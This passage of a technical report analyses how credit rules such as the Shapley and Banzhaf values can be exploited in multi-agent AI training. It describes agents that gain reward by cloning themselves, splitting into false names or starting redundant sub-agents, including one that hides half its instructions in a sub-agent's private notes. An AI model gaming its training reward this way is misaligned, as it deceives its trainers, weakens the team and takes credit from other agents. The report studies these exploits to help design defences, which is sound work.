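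The game must also respect the network. Suppose two workers could finish a task worth 1 without the orchestrator, for example because their code passes the tests once the trainer combines it. The orchestrator is then a null player, but the rule with the orchestrator as root still gives it the whole 1, since neither worker earns anything alone. Ju and Park (2012), in *Hierarchical Outcomes and Collusion Neutrality*, show that if the game need not respect the network, the three axioms are compatible only when the players form a line. An orchestrator linked to each of its workers forms a line with two workers but not with three or more. Cho and Ju state that any tree is enough for associations, but their hierarchical rules fail the null-player axiom in the example above.

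A trainer could try to enforce these conditions by blocking messages between workers and scoring them separately whenever the orchestrator is absent. This would make the axioms compatible by preventing workers from helping one another directly, which could make the team worse at its job.

### No anonymous rule prevents gains from both merging and splitting

A rule that is both merging-proof and splitting-proof would have to leave a group's total unchanged whenever the trainer counts its members as one player. Efficient rules that ignore the players' names cannot do this, even in the simplest tasks. If three agents are all necessary, each gets 1/3. If two of them merge, two necessary players remain and each gets 1/2. The merged pair could raise its credit from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting again.

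Knudsen and Østerdal prove the impossibility without using agents that are worthless alone. Their proof involves three games, and the full team earns 6 in each.

| Game | Worth of single agents | Worth of pairs | Worth of groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 for agents 1 and 2, 2 for agent 3 | 4 for agents 1 and 2, 3 for the others | 6 (full team) |
| Second | 2 each | 4 each | 6 (full team) |
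| Third, with four agents | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |

Suppose an anonymous rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof. In the second game, the agents are interchangeable and get 2 each. If agents 1 and 2 merge, the result is a game between a player worth 4 and a player worth 2, and the merged player must get 4. Merging agents 1 and 2 in the first game produces the same two-player game, so together they must get 4 there too, which leaves 2 for agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so each of the three agents gets 2.

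In the third game, each of the four agents gets 1.5. If three of them merge, the result is a game between a player worth 3 and a player worth 1, and the merged player must get 4.5. Merging agents 2 and 3 in the first game produces the same game. They got 2 each before merging, so merging raises their total from 4 to 4.5, and the rule is not merging-proof after all.

All three games are convex, so the proof covers convex games too. A rule can still prevent one kind of gain. Equal division is merging-proof, since a merged group gets one share instead of several. Giving the whole result to the agent with the highest solo worth is splitting-proof if every agent can earn something alone and separate groups never lose by joining forces. But that rule would leave most of the team with no reward.

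The proof works because v doesn't show whether a player worth 3 used to be two agents or three, yet the rule would have to assign it 4 in one case and 4.5 in the other.

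## Splitting and cloning: when one agent is counted as many

An agent can also add players to the game by posing as several participants, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A trainer who sees three players cannot tell from v whether they are three separate learners or one learner under three names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an AI agent could carry out such an attack by registering repeatedly with an identity service. It also mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million members, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the accounts.

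Extra identities can also appear without any plan to deceive, for example if an orchestrator earns more reward in training when it starts more agents.

### Three ways to add an identity

Suppose agent A starts to act under two names, A₁ and A₂, and the full team's result stays the same. There are three simple ways to divide A's abilities between the names:

- Idle identity: A₁ keeps all of A's abilities and A₂ does nothing.
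- Cloning: A₁ and A₂ can each do all of A's work, so a coalition with either of them is worth what it would be worth with A.
- Splitting: A₁ and A₂ each hold a part of A's abilities that is useless without the other, so a coalition benefits from A only if it includes both.

These are the proxy agreement, the association and the mutual veto again, with a null player as A's partner.

The null-player axiom gives an idle identity no credit. It doesn't apply to a clone, because a clone contributes to every coalition that lacks the original and that A would have helped. It also doesn't apply to the two halves of a split agent, since each half contributes when the other is present. Even when A₂ is idle, the axiom alone doesn't ensure that A₁'s credit stays the same after A₂ joins. That credit does stay the same under the Shapley value, both versions of the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out credit.

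One agent can inflate its share of a fixed team reward under Shapley credit, although Yang and colleagues write that this method divides the reward with "no credit inflation or free-riding".

### A proof from efficiency and symmetry

Suppose a task is worth 1 and any one agent can do it, so every coalition except the empty one is worth 1. Agents A and B are interchangeable, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each of them 1/2. Agent A then enters k extra copies of itself. Any of the k + 2 identities can still do the task alone, so they are all interchangeable and each must get 1/(k + 2). A controls k + 1 of them and collects

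(k + 1)/(k + 2).

One copy of A raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3, and nine copies raise it to 10/11. The proof uses only balance and symmetry, so it covers every rule that satisfies both, including the Shapley value, the normalised Banzhaf value, the nucleolus and equal division. Requiring strong monotonicity or the null-player axiom as well would only shorten the list of rules, and cloning would still raise A's share under all that remained.

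Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, use an example with one copy to show that Shapley payments can reward sellers for duplicating their training data. They also prove that if a market doesn't know who its sellers are, its payments cannot both add up to the revenue and be robust to copying.

A's gain comes out of B's credit. If B bears a private loss of 0.2 for doing the task, four extra copies of A are enough to make B stop, because they reduce B's credit to 1/6. A then collects the full credit of 1. If B responds by making four copies of its own, both agents are back at 1/2, but the trainer is running ten agents for a job that needs one.

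All this assumes that A collects the credit of all its identities, for example because one model runs them and the trainer adds up their rewards. If the identity that decides whether to make a copy receives only its own credit, making one lowers its credit from 1/2 to 1/3, so it learns not to make copies.

When every agent is necessary, an agent can also gain by splitting. For example, one of two necessary agents can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting in two. Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that a mechanism that assigns exact Shapley values to the identities presented to it cannot stop participants from gaining by using false names. Their theorem holds even if every coalition is worth 0 or 1. The example relies only on efficiency and symmetry, so the same conclusion applies to every rule with those two properties.

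Cloning an agent makes the team look more redundant, while splitting one makes it look more fragile, so the same two axioms can reward opposite changes depending on the task.

### Cloning when agents are substitutes

The order of arrival in the Shapley value helps explain when cloning increases A's credit. The first clone to arrive makes A's whole contribution and later clones add nothing, so A's total credit is the average contribution of whichever clone comes first. With one identity, A is equally likely to arrive in any position, but with several, the first tends to arrive early, when few other agents are present. Cloning therefore increases A's credit if A contributes more to small coalitions than to large ones, as it does when the agents are substitutes.

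Han and colleagues prove that cloning never lowers an agent's total Shapley credit in games with diminishing returns. For one extra copy in a game that originally has n players, agent i's gain is

Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × (n − 1 − 2|S|) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The middle factor is positive when S contains fewer than half of the other agents and negative when it contains more than half. Contributions to small coalitions therefore raise the gain from cloning, and contributions to large ones reduce it.

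To show that the sum cannot be negative, Han and colleagues pair each small coalition with a larger one that contains it. With four other agents, p, q, r and s, they can pair p alone with pqr, q with qrs, r with rsp, s with spq, and the empty coalition with pqrs. The two coalitions in each pair have weights of equal size and opposite sign. With diminishing returns, agent i adds at least as much to the smaller coalition as to the larger one, so no pair contributes a negative amount to the sum.

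This requires a pairing that uses every coalition exactly once. Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, guarantees that one exists, because each coalition of a given small size lies inside the same number of coalitions of the matching large size, and each of those large coalitions contains that same number of small ones.

Han and colleagues give an example with three players. Player i adds 3 when alone, an average of 2 when one other player is present, and 1 when both are. Its Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. With one clone, the weights on these contributions change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so its total rises to 7/3. The weights for its raw Banzhaf value are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 before and after cloning, so that total stays at 2. The table continues the example with more copies.

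| Extra copies | Total Shapley value | Total raw Banzhaf value | Total leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0 |

Each further copy raises the Shapley total by less than the last. The total approaches 3, player i's solo worth, because with enough copies, one of them almost always arrives first. When agents are substitutes, an agent can therefore get at most its solo worth by cloning itself.

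Han and colleagues also give an exact test for other semivalues. For each size p, the test is based on the sum of the weights that the rule puts on an agent's average contributions to coalitions of at most p other agents. In games with diminishing returns, cloning never increases an agent's total reward if and only if no number of copies can increase this sum for any p. The Shapley value fails the test at p = 0, where one clone raises the weight from 1/3 to 1/2 in the example.

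An agent might also make imperfect copies, varying its clones' prompts so that they look different and occasionally add something to one another's work. Suppose each altered copy is as useful as the original when no other copy is present, and adds at most ε when one is. Altering all k + 1 identities then raises the agent's total by at most (k + 1)ε over exact copying. A rule that resists exact clones therefore also resists slightly altered ones, apart from this gain.

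Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption for some of the data markets that motivated this work. Han and colleagues trained classifiers on pooled data for three standard tasks, and in each the average contribution of a participant's data fell as the coalition grew. The assumption often fails for teams of specialised agents, because a specialist may be useless without the others.

### Cloning when agents are complements

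A worker that needs a checker loses credit by cloning itself. With one clone, the worker's total Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, reversing the gain that two workers make by merging. With k extra copies, it falls to 1/(k + 2), because the workers get credit only in orderings where the checker comes before all of them.

The gain formula is the same as before, but every pair in Han and colleagues' proof now has the opposite sign. An agent that contributes more when others are present gets less credit if it arrives early. With many clones, its credit again approaches its solo worth, which is zero for a worker without a checker.

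The checker gains what the worker loses. Its Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the worker adds one clone, and to 10/11 with ten identical workers. An orchestrator that is necessary for the task and receives only its own credit would therefore gain by starting redundant workers. If it also collected the workers' credits, its total would always be 1, so it would gain nothing by adding them.

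Many agents are substitutes for some colleagues and complements for others, like the workers in the checker-and-workers game. If the first worker in that game adds a clone, the checker's credit rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and each of the three worker identities gets 1/12. The first worker still gets 2/12 in total, because it gains 1/12 from the other worker and loses 1/12 to the checker. With a second clone, its total falls to 3/20.

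In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) design a data market that assumes complementarity, meaning that each participant's data improves a model more when the others' data is already there. They prove that copying data is not profitable in this market, which also charges a participation fee for each replica. They note that complementarity is sufficient for their proof but not necessary. Han and colleagues' measurements suggest that complementarity does not hold in their three tasks, so a trainer would have to check whether it holds before relying on this kind of protection.

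### Splitting an agent into necessary parts

An agent that splits into parts contributes only when its last part arrives. Splitting therefore has the same effect as arriving later, which helps the agent when it and the other agents are complements and hurts it when they are substitutes.

Burnat and Davidson work out the gain for a task that needs all of n agents. Each starts with a Shapley value of 1/n. If one agent splits into k necessary parts, there are n + k − 1 necessary identities, and the agent collects k/(n + k − 1). Splitting has multiplied its credit by

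nk/(n + k − 1).

In a team of two, splitting into two parts multiplies an agent's credit by 4/3. In a team of ten, it raises the credit from 1/10 to 2/11, a factor of 1.82. For a split into k parts, the factor approaches k as the team grows, because the other agents' loss is spread over more of them.

An agent can gain credit by splitting even if the split makes the team worse. Suppose A and B are both necessary and each identity independently breaks down 10% of the time. The team succeeds in 81% of cases, so each agent gets 0.405. If A splits into two parts that are both necessary, the team succeeds in only 72.9% of cases, and each of the three identities gets 0.243. A's two identities together get 0.486, which is 20% more than before, while the team's success rate falls by 10% and B's credit by 40%. An agent could learn to make such a split by moving half its instructions into a new sub-agent's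 private notes, so that neither can finish the work without the other.

If A and B can each do the task alone, splitting A in two lowers its share from 1/2 to 1/3. A gets credit only when both of its halves arrive before B, which happens in a third of the arrival orders.

Splitting has a different effect when the parts also work separately. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies the "shell company attack", in which a data owner divides a dataset among several subsidiaries. Suppose one block of data is worth 8, two are worth 12, three 14 and four 15. Agents A and B own two blocks each, so each has a Shapley value of 7.5. If A registers its two blocks under separate names, B's value falls to 7 and A's total rises to 8.

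The agents here are substitutes, yet dividing A's abilities pays because each block is still useful without the other. Lee and colleagues prove that such a division raises the owner's expected total if the average worth U(s) of s data points satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

This condition means that returns either diminish more and more slowly or increase faster and faster. It is consistent with the earlier result that two players lose by merging if the presence of outsiders makes them less substitutable. In the example, A's second block adds 4 less than its first when B is absent, but only 1 less when B is present. The gain of 0.5 is a sixth of the difference between 4 and 1.

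### Semivalues that do not add up to the team's result

The proof assumes efficiency and symmetry, so a rule without efficiency might still handle cloning better. The raw Banzhaf value is one such rule, and it is neutral for pairs, meaning that two agents who merge receive the sum of their separate values. Merging an agent with its clone would restore the original game, so an agent and one clone together receive what the agent would receive alone.

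If an agent adds k copies of itself, each identity contributes only when the other k are all absent, so it gets 1/2ᵏ of the agent's original credit. The agent's total is multiplied by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is 1 for one copy, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three. Splitting the agent into k + 1 parts has the same effect, because each part contributes only when the other k are all present, which is as likely as their all being absent.

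Despite this neutrality, cloning can hurt A's rivals. If A and B can each do a task alone, both have a raw Banzhaf value of 1/2. When A adds a clone, A and the clone together still receive 1/2, but B's credit falls to 1/4. If B then stops working because its credit is no longer worth the effort, the combined credit of A and its clone rises to 1.

Leave-one-out credit gives an agent nothing if another agent can fully replace it, so adding a single clone reduces an agent's total credit to zero, even if the agent was essential before. Splitting an agent in two raises its total. If removing A would lower the team's reward by 5, removing either half of A would also lower it by 5, so the two halves together receive 10.

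Burnat and Davidson give a general condition for two agents who are both necessary. Let ω(m, s) be the weight that a semivalue puts on a coalition of s other agents in a game with m players. Agent A starts with a credit of ω(2, 1). After A splits into k parts, each part contributes only when the other k identities are all present, so it gets ω(k + 1, k). Splitting pays when

ω(k + 1, k) > ω(2, 1)/k.

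The Shapley weight is 1/(k + 1), which satisfies the condition for every k of two or more. The raw Banzhaf weight is 1/2ᵏ, so A's total stays the same if it splits into two parts and falls if it splits into more. Leave-one-out credit always has a weight of 1 here, so splitting multiplies A's total by k.

### Why a rule that punishes clones tends to reward splitting

Cloning and splitting have opposite effects because the two games differ only for coalitions that contain exactly one of A₁ and A₂. Such a coalition benefits from A in the clone game but not in the game where A has split. If a coalition contains both, it benefits in both games, and if it contains neither, it benefits in neither.

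Two other games each have one idle name, A₂ in the first and A₁ in the second. A coalition with exactly one of the names benefits from A in one of these games but not the other, just as in the clone and split games. A coalition with both names or neither has the same worth in all four games. So for every coalition, the worths in the clone and split games add up to the same total as the worths in the two games with an idle name.

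Under an additive rule, A's total credits must add up in the same way. If an idle identity also has no effect on A's total, then

(A's total with one clone) + (A's total after splitting in two) = 2 × (A's original credit).

If A gains by cloning in a given game, it would lose the same amount by splitting, and vice versa. In each game, a rule of this kind therefore cannot penalize both acts, and must either reward one of them or be neutral to both.

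Among such semivalues, only the raw Banzhaf value is neutral in every game. Neutrality requires each clone to get half of the original credit, so a coalition must have the same weight whether or not it includes an idle identity. All coalitions therefore have equal weight.

The table gives the sign of the change in A's total credit when A adds one identity. "Substitutes" means that A never contributes more when another agent joins a coalition, and "complements" means that A never contributes less. In every case, no agent lowers a coalition's value by joining it. Plus and minus entries can become zero in special cases, for example if A's leave-one-out credit was already zero.

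| Rule | Idle identity | Clone, substitutes | Clone, complements | Two necessary parts, substitutes | Two necessary parts, complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | + | − | − | + |
| Normalised Banzhaf value | 0 | + | − | − | + |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0 | − | − | + | + |
| Solo worth | 0 | + | + | − | − |
| Equal division | + | + | + | + | + |

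Solo worth, v({i}), is the only semivalue that never rewards an agent for weakening others, but it does little to deter cloning. Each clone receives the full solo worth, so an agent with ten identities receives ten times as much. Equal division also removes the incentive to weaken others, but it rewards an agent for adding identities by any method.

### An honest backup or a self-serving clone

A trainer may want two agents that can do the same job, so that one can take over if the other fails. But v is the same whether the second agent is a backup that learned the job independently or a clone that the first agent added to raise its own share.

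Suppose any one of three agents can do a task worth 1. If the three are separate learners, an equal split of 1/3 each seems right. If two of them are A and its clone, the trainer would prefer to give that pair 1/2 in total and the remaining agent 1/2. But v is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only v must give the same credits. It is also impossible to tell from v which two of the three identities belong together.

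The raw Banzhaf value avoids rewarding the clone by giving each identity 1/4, but it treats separate learners the same way. If a third honest agent learns the job, it gets 1/4, and the credit of the other two falls from 1/2 to 1/4 each. With ten honest agents, each gets 1/512, or about 0.002, which is almost no reward for being able to step in.

Burnat and Davidson make the same point about two identical accounts, which may belong to one owner or two. They describe this as a limit on what can be learned from the reports, not as a contradiction between symmetry and resistance to copying. The raw Banzhaf value supports their view, since it is symmetric and does not reward cloning, but it cannot reward honest backups more than clones.

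The same problem arises when an AI system combines agents' reports instead of dividing credit among them. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two matching answers to a yes-or-no question from sources that are each right 70% of the time. The probability that the shared answer is right is still 70% if one source copied the other, but 84.5% if the sources are independent. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can give the correct probability in both cases.

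Sometimes v does show whether a second identity is useful. Suppose each of two agents fails 10% of the time. The pair succeeds 99% of the time if they fail independently, but only 90% if they always fail together. A trainer who tests the pair often enough can see the difference.

Copies of one language model fall between exact duplicates and independent agents. Bara had a small model estimate companies' revenues from short memos and found that its errors on repeated readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.719. On Bara's estimates, adding a second copy of this model and averaging the two readings reduces the variance of the total error by about 9%, compared with about 33% if the reading errors were independent.

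However, an agent's usefulness to the team doesn't reveal who owns it. Two agents with different owners may run the same model and fail on the same inputs, and one owner may run two different models that cover each other's failures well. The trainer can test the pair to see whether the second agent makes the team more reliable, but needs other information to find out who will collect that agent's reward.

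## Limits on false identities: difficulty, cost and knowledge of origin

A trainer who can't tell which agents share an owner might still be safe if profitable false identities were too hard to find or too expensive to run. Otherwise the trainer needs evidence of where each identity came from.

### Splitting in weighted voting games

A weighted voting game gives each agent a weight and sets a quota. A coalition is worth 1 if its members' weights add up to at least the quota, and 0 otherwise. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2011), Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues suggest that a weight could be the time, money or battery power that an agent contributes, and the quota the amount that a task requires. An agent that uses false names divides its weight among them. In games where every coalition is worth 0 or 1, game theorists call the Shapley value the Shapley-Shubik index.

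In the table, three agents each start with a weight of 2 and a credit of 1/3. One of them then splits into two names with a weight of 1 each.

| Quota | Splitter's Shapley value after the split | Splitter's normalised Banzhaf value after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, the task needs all the available weight, so both names are necessary and the splitter gains credit. With a quota of 5, the other two agents need only one of the names, so the splitter loses credit, as does a worker that clones itself when it depends on a checker. With a quota of 4, the splitter's total credit stays the same.

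The same split can also lower an agent's share under one rule and raise it under the other. With weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5, splitting the largest agent in half lowers its combined Shapley value from 0.4 to 0.33 but raises its combined normalised Banzhaf value from 0.29 to 0.33.

Aziz and colleagues prove that in a game with n agents, splitting in two multiplies an agent's Shapley value by at least 2/(n + 1) and at most 2n/(n + 1). They prove this by counting the orders of arrival in which an agent is pivotal, meaning that it brings the coalition up to the quota.

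The lower limit comes from taking an order in which the agent is pivotal and replacing the agent with its two names, side by side. One of the names is pivotal whichever comes first, so each old order produces at least two new ones. The upper limit comes from keeping the other agents in the same order and counting the ways to put at least one name in the gap where the agent was pivotal. There are 2 ways to put both names there and 2(n − 1) ways to put one there and the other elsewhere, so each old order produces at most 2n new ones. The new game has n + 1 times as many orders, so dividing both counts by n + 1 gives the two limits.

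The largest possible gain and loss are therefore the same fraction of the original credit, (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 82% in a team of ten. Under the normalised Banzhaf value, an agent can at most double its credit by splitting in two.

### Why the raw and normalised Banzhaf values disagree

In unanimity games, splitting into several names never increases an agent's total credit under the raw Banzhaf value but always increases it under the normalised one. If a task needs three agents and one of them splits into three necessary names, the task then needs five.

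| Rule | Splitter's total | Each other agent | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf value before the split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Raw Banzhaf value after the split | 3/16 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| Normalised Banzhaf value before the split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Normalised Banzhaf value after the split | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The splitter's raw credit falls by a quarter, but each of the other agents loses three quarters. Normalising makes up for the fall in the team's total, and most of the increase goes to the splitter. Aziz and Paterson (2009) give the general proof in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*. All the necessary names are interchangeable, so a splitter with k names in a game that began with n agents gets k/(n + k − 1) of the credit, the same as under the Shapley value.

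A trainer who uses the raw Banzhaf value must be careful about rescaling, because dividing credits by each team's own total changes an agent's incentive to split into several identities. Multiplying every credit by the same constant in every run doesn't affect that incentive.

### How hard it is to predict a profitable split

Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can profit by splitting is NP-hard, even if it may only split into two equal halves. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists generally believe that no method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

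The proof relies on the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same total. For the normalised Banzhaf value, each number a in the list becomes an agent with weight 8a. The potential splitter has weight 2, and the quota is 2 more than half the total weight of the other agents. If no group of the other agents has exactly half their total weight, every group either reaches the quota alone or falls short by more than 2. The potential splitter is then a null player, and so are any names it splits into. If some group has exactly half, the potential splitter gains by splitting in two. A quick test for beneficial splits would therefore solve the partition problem. A similar construction with one extra agent covers the Shapley value.

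Rey and Rothe (2018), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, show that the problem is probably even harder. For a fixed number of names, it is complete for the class PP, which means that it is as hard as any problem in that class. PP contains the problems that amount to deciding whether at least half of the possible runs of a randomised computation end in "yes". The result holds for two or more names under the Shapley value and for three or more under the raw Banzhaf value. Using two names never changes the total raw Banzhaf value, so that case requires no computation.

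One of Rey and Rothe's constructions shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent of weight 3 can split into three names of weight 1. One other agent has weight 1, and the quota and all the remaining agents' weights are even. Under the raw Banzhaf value, splitting increases the agent's total value exactly when more groups of the even-weight agents fall short of the quota by 2 than by 4. To find out, the agent would have to compare these two counts, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional agent.

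### Finding a profitable split by trial and error

These proofs concern an agent trying to predict whether a split will increase its reward. An agent in training can try one and see, because the trainer calculates the credit for whatever the agent did. If an orchestrator sometimes divides a job between two sub-agents instead of giving it to one, and receives more reward when it does, training will make the division more common.

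A trainer who can't calculate exact credits will estimate them from a sample of coalitions, but an agent can still learn from those estimates that splitting raises its credit. Suppose a split raises the agent's credit by 0.05, and the credit in each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. After about 800 runs with the split and 800 without it, the difference between the averages would be twice its standard error. With noisier credits, the agent would take longer to find the exploit, but also longer to learn its job.

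The hardness results also depend on large teams with large weights. Aziz and Paterson give an algorithm that finds the best split efficiently if the weights are small whole numbers and the agent can use only a limited number of names. A team of ten agents has 1,024 coalitions, so calculating its credits exactly is easy once the trainer has measured each coalition's value.

Aziz and colleagues tested how common profitable splits are in random games with 5 to 24 agents. The weights averaged 200, and the quota could be any value between zero and the total weight. For each game, a simple program tried every way to divide one agent's weight into two whole numbers and estimated the resulting credits by sampling. It found a profitable split in more than 95.5% of games under the Shapley value and more than 92.5% under the normalised Banzhaf value.

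In every setting, however, fewer than 40% of the splits raised the agent's credit under the Shapley value, and in most settings more than 70% lowered it. An agent that tried splits at random would therefore usually lose credit at first, and training might discourage splitting before the agent found a split that raised its credit. This gives some protection if the agent rarely experiments or the game changes from task to task, but little if the same kind of task keeps coming up. Protection is especially weak if that task needs every agent, because any split into necessary parts then raises the agent's credit.

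### A price for each name

A trainer could charge an agent for each name it uses. In a task that needs all of n agents, one agent with k necessary names gets a total Shapley value of k/(n + k − 1). One more name raises this by

(k + 1)/(n + k) − k/(n + k − 1) = (n − 1) / [(n + k − 1)(n + k)].

Burnat and Davidson point out that this gain shrinks with each added name, so if names have any positive price, an agent eventually stops adding them. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks for a task worth 1.

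| Names used | Total credit, team of two | Gain from the last name | Total credit, team of ten | Gain from the last name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – | 0.100 | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.308 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.024 | 0.400 | 0.043 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.018 | 0.438 | 0.038 |

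At a price of 0.04 of the task's worth per name, an agent would use four names in a team of two and six in a team of ten. To make a second name unprofitable in a team of n, the price must be at least (n − 1)/[n(n + 1)]. This minimum is highest for teams of two or three, at 1/6 of the task's worth. The same prices deter cloning if any one agent can do the task alone, because an agent that turns itself into k clones in a team of n also gets a total share of k/(n + k − 1).

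The price must be higher in other games. Suppose one agent can do a task alone, and any five of the other ten can do it together. The first agent's Shapley value is 0.45. If it adds one clone, the two have a combined value of 0.68, a gain of 0.23.

The trainer can charge for names without knowing who owns them. An agent can't avoid the charge by hiding a name, since a name that the trainer doesn't count earns no credit. Charging for computation is less reliable, because a false name that only passes on a password uses almost no computation.

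In a market, such a charge could drive out honest participants. In the team of ten, a charge of 0.082 would take most of an honest agent's credit of 0.1. In training, a fixed charge has no effect on an agent that can't change the number of names or decline to take part, because it lowers the reward for every action equally. But it affects an orchestrator that decides how many sub-agents to start. An orchestrator rewarded with the team's full result would not start a sub-agent that would raise the expected result by 0.1 if the charge were 1/6. The trainer has to choose a charge high enough to stop false names but low enough to allow useful help, and the right charge depends on the game.

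### Grouping names by evidence

For data markets, Burnat and Davidson propose quotient semivalues, which calculate credit for groups of related data instead of individual names. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compare the submitted pieces of data and link any two that seem to be the same item. The evidence could be matching file hashes, similar content or a shared source record. Pieces that are connected through a chain of links form a group.
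2. Reduce each group to a standard version, for example by keeping only one copy of each duplicate, so that extra copies don't affect the measured results.
3. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the groups as players.
4. Divide each group's credit among the names that submitted the data in it.

The same idea applies to agents. If A and B can each do a task alone and A adds nine clones, A's ten names would normally collect 10/11 of the credit. Putting those names in one group restores the two-player game, so A's names together get 1/2. Grouping also restores A's original credit if A has instead split itself into parts that are all necessary.

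Burnat and Davidson prove that an owner gains nothing from false names under two conditions. The attack must leave the groups and their standard versions unchanged, and the owner's names must together get the same share of each group's credit as the owner would get under one name. Splitting a group's credit equally among names can violate the second condition if the group wrongly includes someone else's data. For example, if A and B are wrongly grouped together, A gets half of the group's credit under one name but three quarters under three.

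Burnat and Davidson tested the method with eight data providers, who each supplied 60 examples for training a classifier. One provider attacked, either by splitting its data among three names without overlap or by copying data across extra names. The table shows the attacker's total credit as a multiple of the credit it would get by being honest, averaged over 50 random seeds.

| Players and rule | Clean split into three | Exact duplicates |
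|---|---|---|
| Names, Shapley value | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Names, raw Banzhaf value | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Groups based on true owners, Shapley value | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Groups based on source records, Shapley value | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Groups based on a similarity of at least 0.99, Shapley value | 1.61 | 0.96 |

All three kinds of grouping stopped the duplicates, and the results for near-duplicates were the same. But only knowledge of the true owners stopped the clean split. The three names had no data in common, so comparing examples could not link them, and the source records identified individual examples, not their owners. The raw Banzhaf value made both attacks unprofitable without any grouping, although its credits don't add up to the team's result.

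Grouping data too loosely can be worse than not grouping it at all. When the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.85, the gain from the clean split rose to 1.84, because the method had put data from different providers in the same groups, where the attacker's three names received three shares. In a test with deliberate errors in the ownership links, the gain from near-duplicates rose to 2.46 when 40% of unrelated pairs were wrongly linked, but only to 1.13 when 40% of the true links were missed.

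Some of this damage comes from sharing credit equally among names. With 20% false links, dividing credit according to the number of distinct examples each name supplied reduced a clean split's gain from 1.82 to 0.84. But this method requires a reliable way to decide who owns an example that several names submit.

The right threshold also varies with the type of data. For one set of images, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-duplicates. For news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 did so, but at 0.95 and above the attacker received 1.78 times the credit it would have received honestly, because altered copies were no longer similar enough to link.

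Burnat and Davidson developed a way to predict a safe range of thresholds in advance and tested it on a new set of images. As predicted, thresholds below the range inflated the attacker's credit, and the tested thresholds inside it did not. However, the attack gained nothing on those images even without grouping, so the test shows only that the method could avoid doing harm there.

### Adding up the value of fixed parts

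The Faithful Group Shapley Value of Lee and colleagues removes the gain from a clean split of data without identifying the owners. It calculates a Shapley value for each piece of data and gives each owner the sum for its pieces. In the earlier example, four interchangeable blocks are worth 15 together, so each has a value of 3.75. An owner of two blocks gets 7.5 whether it registers them under one name or two.

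Lee and colleagues derive this rule from an axiom they call faithfulness, under which a group's credit doesn't depend on how the rest of the data is grouped. When every piece is its own group, the usual axioms give each piece its Shapley value. If some pieces then combine into a group, the others keep the same credit by faithfulness. By efficiency, the new group gets the remaining credit, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. By faithfulness again, the group gets this same amount however the other pieces are grouped.

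This protects against regrouping a fixed set of data, but an owner could still add copies, which would count as new pieces. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two defences by grouping copies into single items, then adding up the Shapley values of each owner's items.

Measuring the pieces separately also allows the data overvaluation attack that Zheng and colleagues studied. Their defence, Truth-Shapley, treats each owner as one player, but an owner might gain by registering as several owners. A trainer who knows the true owners can treat each as one player and prevent both attacks.

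Adding up fixed parts is harder for agents than for data, because an agent has no obvious smallest part the way a dataset has separate examples. If the trainer treated each sub-agent or message as a part, an orchestrator could create more of them.

### Why similar reports do not reveal their origin

A trainer can't always detect clones by comparing what agents write, because two agents that give the same answer may have reached it independently or one may have copied the other. In the earlier example of two matching answers from sources that are each right 70% of the time, Bara shows that a rule which sees only the answers must misstate the probability that they are right by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of these two cases.

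Ignoring a common origin can make a method much too confident. Bara gave a language model a short memo about a fictional company and collected up to 32 separate estimates of the company's revenue. A method that treated the estimates as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32.

In another experiment, Bara varied wording and origin separately. Each set of four reports came either from one memo or from four independent ones, and a program gave the explanations similar or dissimilar wording without changing the estimates. A clustering method then grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations. Making the wording dissimilar raised the average number of groups by 1.43, while using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.04. No similarity threshold worked well, because each one either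 merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos with similar wording or separated at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo with dissimilar wording.

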